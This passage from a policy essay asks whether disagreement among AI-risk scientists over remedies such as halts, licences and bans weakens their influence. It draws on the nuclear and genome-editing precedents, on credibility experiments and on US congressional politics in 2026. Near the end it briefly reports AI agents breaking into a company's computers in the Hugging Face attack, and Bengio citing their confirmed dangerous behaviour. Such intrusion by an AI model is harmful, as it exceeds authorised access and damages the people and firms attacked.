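In May 2025, by contrast, three organisations asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Two are scientific societies for gene and cell therapy, and the third, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies among others. In the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the societies, said scientists lacked the tools to make the technique safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The organisations also wanted stronger laws, no funding for researchers who ignored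 them, and restrictions on equipment. Their members develop somatic treatments, and they feared that a premature attempt at heritable editing would damage trust in the whole field. They therefore have a commercial reason to support the moratorium, but this does not make their safety concerns less valid.

Their call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* pointed out, but most existing law is already consistent with it. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found that 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos in December 2020. Japan already barred the practice but had no penalties, so its parliament added them in July 2026 (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026)). The penalties take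 effect in July 2027, and researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory under government supervision, according to UA.News. South Africa is a partial exception, because its health department issued guidelines in 2024 with a more encouraging tone.

Pressure on these laws now comes from companies and better tools. CRISPR's original form cuts both strands of the DNA, which has caused large unintended changes in embryos. A newer form, base editing, changes a single letter. The biologist Amander Clark, quoted in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), said that six years earlier she had thought gene editing in human embryos "was a non-starter". Two studies that used base editing in embryos had made it seem possible to her again, though other scientists warned of significant obstacles.

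Several start-ups have shown interest in using such techniques in pregnancies, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One of the newest, Origin Genomics in New York, wants to prove that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). The pathway's supporters asked for this kind of evidence. In November 2025 the three organisations repeated their call and rejected the argument that editing should go ahead because "the technology is ready", replying that nobody had shown it to be safe (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, added two other reasons to wait: the lack of medical need and unsettled questions of ethics and governance.

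Lander and his colleagues wanted to prevent this situation, in which a company that met the technical criteria would have a strong claim to proceed even if society had not agreed. So far the prohibition has survived the dispute, and nobody is known to have announced another such birth since those from He's experiments. But many countries had adopted their bans before 2018, so the scientists were arguing about a norm that largely existed, while people who want a norm against superintelligence would have to create one.

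### Other causes in both cases

The nuclear history contains two separate decisions, which makes three outcomes to compare.

| | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Test ban, 1958–63 | Genome editing since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among scientists | Nearly complete among official advisers, but not outside the committee | Low, on both danger and remedy | High on waiting, low on a moratorium |
| What a state gives up | A weapon its rival may build | Tests in the open, but not underground | Little of military value |
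| Can others detect a violation? | Probably, at the first test | Easily in the atmosphere, doubtful underground | Not reliably, unless someone reveals it |
| Public pressure | Almost none, because the debate was secret | Strong | Moderate, against "designer babies" |
| Result | No restraint | A partial ban | Widespread prohibition |

Agreement among scientists probably does not hurt their cause, even though the most united group of advisers achieved nothing. The cases in the first and last rows differed in what governments feared. Truman feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb, whereas no government feared that a rival would gain military power by editing the genes of a few children. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also gave both superpowers a reason to want a treaty, so historians cannot isolate the effect of Pauling and Teller's quarrel in 1963.

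The choice of cases adds a further bias. Both are famous and well documented because governments eventually acted or a scandal occurred. Scientists have probably split over many other dangers that governments ignored, and those disputes would be harder to find. AI also combines features that appear separately in these cases. States see a strategic advantage in it, as they did in the hydrogen bomb, and private companies are developing it for profit, as with embryo editing.

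The documents show how opponents used particular disagreements, such as Robb's questions about a single sentence or the argument over muffled explosions, but not how much influence the scientists would have had if they had agreed. To estimate that, researchers need experiments in which people hear the same warning with and without a dispute over the remedy.

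## Does disagreement over remedies weaken authority?

Scientists have authority over a government when it believes them and acts on their advice. A minister may believe Hinton's warning and still not know whether to adopt his remedy, Bengio's or Yudkowsky's. Disagreement over remedies could therefore reduce the scientists' influence on policy without making them less credible.

### What the theories predict

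Haas argues that governments turn to networks of experts when they face a problem they don't understand. If the experts share a policy aim, officials can adopt their solution along with their explanation. If the experts agree only on the explanation, they can still put the problem on the agenda, but officials have to choose a solution on other grounds, such as its cost or the strength of the lobbies behind it. If he is right, the AI scientists should be good at spreading the warning but much worse at determining what governments do about it.

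The political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013) argues in *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* that internal cohesion is one of the main sources of a network's influence, and that it comes partly from frequent meetings and shared professional norms. If she is right, the scientists who met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai should have more influence than an equally eminent group whose members only sign the same letters.

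On the other hand, making several demands may attract more people. Suppose a halt, licences and strict liability each have the support of 40 percent of voters, and 75 percent support at least one. Separate campaigns for the three could then interest 75 percent of voters in the danger, but no single law would have a majority. Disagreement could thus help scientists get attention but hurt them when a legislature has to vote on a single bill.

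A radical demand may also make a moderate one look acceptable. A legislator who once thought licences for AI were extreme may see them as a compromise after hearing Yudkowsky ask for a worldwide halt. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. But a radical flank could harm the movement if people judge all of it by its most extreme members.

To test these predictions directly, researchers would need to show participants experts who agree about a danger but disagree about the remedy. Most experiments instead feature a single scientist who recommends a policy, or scientists who disagree about the facts.

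### One scientist, one policy

Most people seem to tolerate policy recommendations from scientists, although many scientists fear that making any will lose them the public's trust. In the survey *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, only 23 percent of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies.

John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested this fear in an experiment published in 2017. According to IFLScience, they showed 1,235 people a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts. In the mildest post, he reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he recommended a specific action, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants. Only recommending more nuclear plants hurt his credibility, and the effect was slight,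 Eos reported before the study was published.

Limiting coal and building nuclear plants are both remedies for climate change, so what a scientist recommends seems to matter more than whether he recommends anything. An AI scientist who asks for incident reports probably risks less authority than one who accepts military strikes on data centres as a last resort. But each participant saw only one man with one proposal, so the experiment did not test the effect of disagreement between scientists.

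*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) extended the test to four subjects. Each of 2,453 American adults read an article by the same fictional Dr Wilson. In one version he only described a danger. In another he also recommended a law that most people would accept, such as requiring restaurants to post signs about hand-washing and flu. In the third he recommended a more divisive law, such as compulsory yearly flu shots for all Americans. Participants rated his credibility on an eight-point scale.

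The table shows how much each recommendation changed his rating compared with the article that only described the danger. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, one too large to be easily explained by chance. The figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixed errors in the researchers' data that had not affected their main conclusions.

| Subject | Widely accepted law | Divisive law |
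|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

Compulsory flu shots were the only proposal that significantly reduced Dr Wilson's credibility. Participants who read about them were more inclined to think he was promoting his political views and less inclined to think he wanted to serve the public. In the articles about severe weather, even the divisive law made him more credible. On climate change, only the milder of the two laws made him more credible.

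The organisers of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* gained signatures by leaving out any remedy, but they may not have gained credibility with the public. A modest proposal that nearly all the signatories accepted might have made them slightly more believable. This is a guess, because Beall and colleagues didn't ask about AI, and the AI policies that divide a panel of scientists may not be the ones that divide Americans. Beall's team, like Kotcher's, also tested only one scientist at a time.

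Activism itself seems to reduce scientists' credibility slightly. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), Americans compared profiles of scientists. In the first study, with 491 participants, a scientist who attended rallies seemed slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, but was equally persuasive. In the second, with 636, a scientist who took part in civil disobedience also lowered trust in the whole field. Another recent American experiment, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found that scientists' involvement in a climate protest had no effect on any of the outcomes measured. Any loss of credibility from activism comes from how scientists campaign and would arise even if they all wanted the same law.

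### Disputes about facts

The evidence that disagreement does harm is much stronger when experts disagree about the facts. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how far scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even modest dissent raised doubts about whether the problem existed and reduced support for dealing with it. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes one of the comparisons, between 80 and 98 percent agreement among scientists. Support was highest among participants who heard nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because people assume that scientists agree unless told otherwise.

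*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, 2020) separates disagreement among experts from three other kinds of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, margins of error, and the general point that science is never final. Disagreement usually had negative effects on the audience, while margins of error usually had no effect or a positive one. An AI scientist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent may therefore lose little trust by giving a range, but could lose more when a colleague says the risk is close to zero. The review did not treat disagreement over remedies as a separate kind.

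Trust in a scientist also depends on who the critic is. In the experiment *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants trusted a scientist less when the critic was an expert on the subject than when the critic's expertise was unrelated. They trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a vested interest. Only participants who knew a fair amount about science made these distinctions. If the same holds for remedies, Amodei's rejection of a halt would reduce trust in its supporters less than the same rejection from Bengio would, because Amodei runs a company that a halt would affect.

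Scientists can't be assumed to keep their authority when they disagree. A voter might treat the share of scientists who believe in a problem as the chance that it is real. Suppose a measure costs 90 and would prevent harm worth 100 if the problem is real. The voter supports it when 98 percent of scientists agree, because the expected benefit is 98, but opposes it if agreement drops to 80 percent, because the expected benefit is then only 80.

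Now suppose that all the scientists agree the problem is real, but half think only measure A would work and half think only measure B would. Each measure costs 90. The voter is sure the problem is real but gives each measure a 50 percent chance of preventing it, so each has an expected benefit of 50, which is less than it costs. The voter still accepts the scientists' authority on the danger, but they have lost their influence over the response. If A and B would both work, and the scientists disagree only about which is better, each still has a benefit of 100 and the voter can support either.

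Only some of the remedies that AI scientists propose conflict. Licences and liability could each reduce the risk, and a supporter of one can usually accept the other. Yudkowsky, however, believes that slowing down work on today's methods would only delay the disaster, so a voter who listens to him has less reason to support a slowdown.

People who follow the AI debate also hear scientists disagree about the danger itself. LeCun thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely, and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026 that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming", as Common Dreams reported. Aklin and Urpelainen's result applies to these disputes much better than to the one between Bengio and Amodei. A poll that found falling trust in AI scientists could not show which dispute caused the fall.

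Scientists' agreement on the facts doesn't guarantee public support for action. In the experiment *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, people who learned how much scientists agree changed some of their beliefs about the climate, but did not become more likely to think policy action was justified or to donate money to the cause.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

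*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) came closer to testing a split over remedies. Participants in its two online experiments first read about an activist group whose aims and methods varied, then about a moderate group that the researchers always described in the same way.

The larger experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged energy companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group lobbied governments, organised peaceful demonstrations and taught the public about the science.

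The first group's tactics affected support for the moderate group, which scored 73.2 on a 100-point scale when the first group was violent and 69.3 when it was peaceful. Participants saw the moderates as less radical next to a violent group and identified with them more. The other experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants and produced a similar effect, with scores of 5.25 compared with 5.01 on a seven-point scale.

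The first group's demands made almost no difference to support for the moderates. Averaged over both kinds of tactics, the moderate climate group scored about 71.0 when the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years and 71.5 when it wanted to end their use within a year. A radical demand did hurt the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, a group that wanted people to stop eating animals scored 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for one that wanted better farm conditions and less meat-eating.

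The choice between phasing out fossil fuels and ending their use within a year resembles the choice between pacing and a halt. The other group's demand had so little effect that the experiment gives little reason to think calls for a halt either make licensing look reasonable or discredit it. Supporters of a halt have mostly used moderate tactics. Yudkowsky writes essays and books, Irreplaceable has paid for a publicity campaign, and in November people held a March Against AI Extinction in London.

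Simpson and colleagues measured support for activist groups, though, and people may judge scientists differently. They also did not tell participants that the two groups disagreed, whereas Amodei and Bengio disagree in public. Participants read about the groups within minutes of each other, which made them more likely to contrast the two. The researchers think the benefit could shrink or even turn into harm if opponents convinced the public that the groups were really one. A company could try this by claiming that everyone who supports licensing secretly wants a shutdown.

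The next table puts several of these results on one scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A change of 0.14 would move a participant from the middle of the group to above about 56 percent of it.

| What participants learned | What they judged | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A critic is an expert on the subject, not on something else | The scientist criticised | −0.39 |
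| A scientist wants compulsory flu shots | That scientist | −0.27 |
| A climate scientist wants a divisive law | That scientist | −0.01 |
| Another climate group uses violent tactics | The moderate group | +0.14 |
| Another climate group makes a radical demand | The moderate group | +0.02 |

The largest effect comes from a dispute about facts. The last row is the nearest to a dispute over remedies, and its effect is close to zero. But these experiments differ too much to prove that factual disputes always do more harm.

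### Studies of opinion about AI

Research on AI has so far focused on the danger and on whom people trust to manage it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. After the event, 96 percent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that AI risk should be a global priority. These results suggest that the warning can persuade newcomers who come to listen, but they don't show what those newcomers would think if the speakers disagreed about the solution.

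*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced forms of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research and the arguments that change their minds. Neither study tested how people react when scientists who agree on the danger propose different remedies.

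Medicine is a closer comparison, since health experts often give conflicting advice about the same disease. *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust* (Mainous, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) examines this in a survey of 5,842 Americans. But a survey can't show whether conflicting advice makes people distrust doctors or people who already distrust them notice more conflicts.

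An experiment on AI could avoid this problem by randomly giving people one of four short articles:

1. Two scientists warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. They give the same warning, and both recommend licences.
3. They give the same warning, but one recommends licences and the other a ban on superintelligence.
4. One gives the warning, and the other says there is no such danger.

The researchers could ask participants how serious the danger is, how much they trust the scientists, and whether they want the government to act. Comparing the answers for the second and third articles would show the effect of disagreement over remedies, although the researchers would also need a version in which both scientists recommend a ban, in case people dislike bans. Comparing the answers for the third and fourth would show whether a dispute about the facts is worse.

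Researchers would need about 4,000 participants, counting those for the extra version. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, they need about 16/0.14², or roughly 800 people, for each article. They would also have to repeat the experiment with officials or legislators' staff, because Haas's theory is about the people who make policy, and they may react differently from the public.

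### Attention in autumn 2026

The scientists have kept governments' attention despite publicly asking for different remedies for more than three years. Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September, and Hinton attended a closed briefing for US senators and planned to speak to a group of government leaders in November. The scientists might have had more access if they had agreed, but there is no way to know.

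Bengio's speech also shows how a scientist can handle the disagreement. He told the council that many people suspected the AI companies' warnings were "a marketing stunt", and relied on scientists' authority about the facts to answer them, saying that many independent experts had confirmed the AI agents' dangerous behaviour. His main requests, such as licences, insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents, are compatible with each other. He mentioned neither a pause nor the prohibition on superintelligence that he had endorsed eleven months earlier, though he said that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm.

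Scientists who propose no remedies can expect to be criticized for vagueness instead. Fortune, for example, remarked that the *Statement on AI Risk* was hardly more nuanced than the pause letter. When Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, objected that Wang "offers no solution" beyond vague advice. Fithian proposed an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China. Neither complaint is evidence that disagreement puts people off.

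Public opinion has also moved in the direction the scientists want. Wiblin cites figures showing that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. These questions were about the general direction, on which the warning scientists largely agree. Respondents did not have to choose between a treaty halt and licences, and many who agreed on the direction might split if they did.

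The polls also don't show that the scientists persuaded anyone. Wiblin, who wants stricter rules himself, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to build support in Congress. People may have become worried because AI agents broke into a company's computers, and they might have worried even if every scientist had stayed silent. Expert warnings made it easier to see the attack as a sign of a larger danger, but no poll separates the effect of the warnings from that of the attack.

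### No agreed core in Congress

Congress seems at first to fit Haas's prediction. In early December, the Associated Press found several bills and drafts in circulation, some bipartisan, but no clear consensus on which core ideas would survive. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and kill switches.

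Lawmakers have also used the scientists' warnings to support their own remedies, which fits Haas's account well. Sanders did so when he quoted Hinton, who has signed a call for a ban but now mostly promotes approval before release. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked how many more scientists and engineers had to warn of the dangers before Congress regulated the industry, then demanded a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

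But most of the scientists' disagreements aren't holding up the bills. According to the Associated Press, lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. The scientists' statements hardly address either question. The first matters a great deal to companies, which would prefer one set of rules to fifty.

President Trump is another obstacle. He opposes rules that could hinder the industry because he considers the industry vital to international competition and the American stock market. He would still have both reasons even if Bengio, Amodei and Yudkowsky agreed on a bill. Partisan conflict probably matters less than usual, since the two parties' voters hold similar views and several Republican senators want Congress to act.

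Disagreement among scientists could still affect a close vote. If a united group of scientists would win over five more senators for a licensing bill, disagreement could leave the bill short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster or the 67 needed to override a veto.

| Votes without agreement | Votes with agreement | What agreement would change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | Nothing, because the bill still fails in the Senate |
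| 58 | 63 | The bill passes the Senate, but Trump can still stop it |
| 62 | 67 | The Senate can override a veto, if the House does too |

The bill loses five votes in every row because the scientists disagree, but the last row is the only one where those votes could decide whether it becomes law. No count of votes for such a bill exists yet, so we can't say which row is closest to the truth.

Comparing measures is more informative. Almost all the scientists who warn of catastrophe could accept compulsory incident reports, which Wiblin thinks might win very large majorities. They disagree about the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which is still in committee. This pattern would make sense if agreement among experts helped measures pass. But reports also cost companies far less than a halt, so lobbying alone could explain it.

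We can separate the two explanations by looking at measures that experts agree on but that are politically difficult, or that are politically easy but divide experts. California's SB 1047 is one example. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported it, but several large AI companies opposed it and it failed. Agreement among these three was not enough, though scientists as a whole were divided, since LeCun opposed the bill.

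Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support stronger export controls on advanced chips, although the scientists have no common position on them, as the conflict between Amodei's plan and the computing treaty shows. Chip makers would lose sales, but the controls appeal to legislators who worry about China. That concern seems to matter more here than expert agreement or the industry's lost sales.

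These two examples suggest that the scientists' disagreement is not the main reason Congress has passed no strong law. The disagreement could matter more after another serious incident. Wiblin expects that politicians would then be far more willing to act, many of them knowing little about AI, and that campaigners would unite behind a slogan as simple as "ban superintelligence". He therefore wants experts to draft good legislation beforehand. Russell and Tegmark both signed the 2025 call for such a ban but have described it differently, and a legislator with a few days to write the law would have to choose between their versions.
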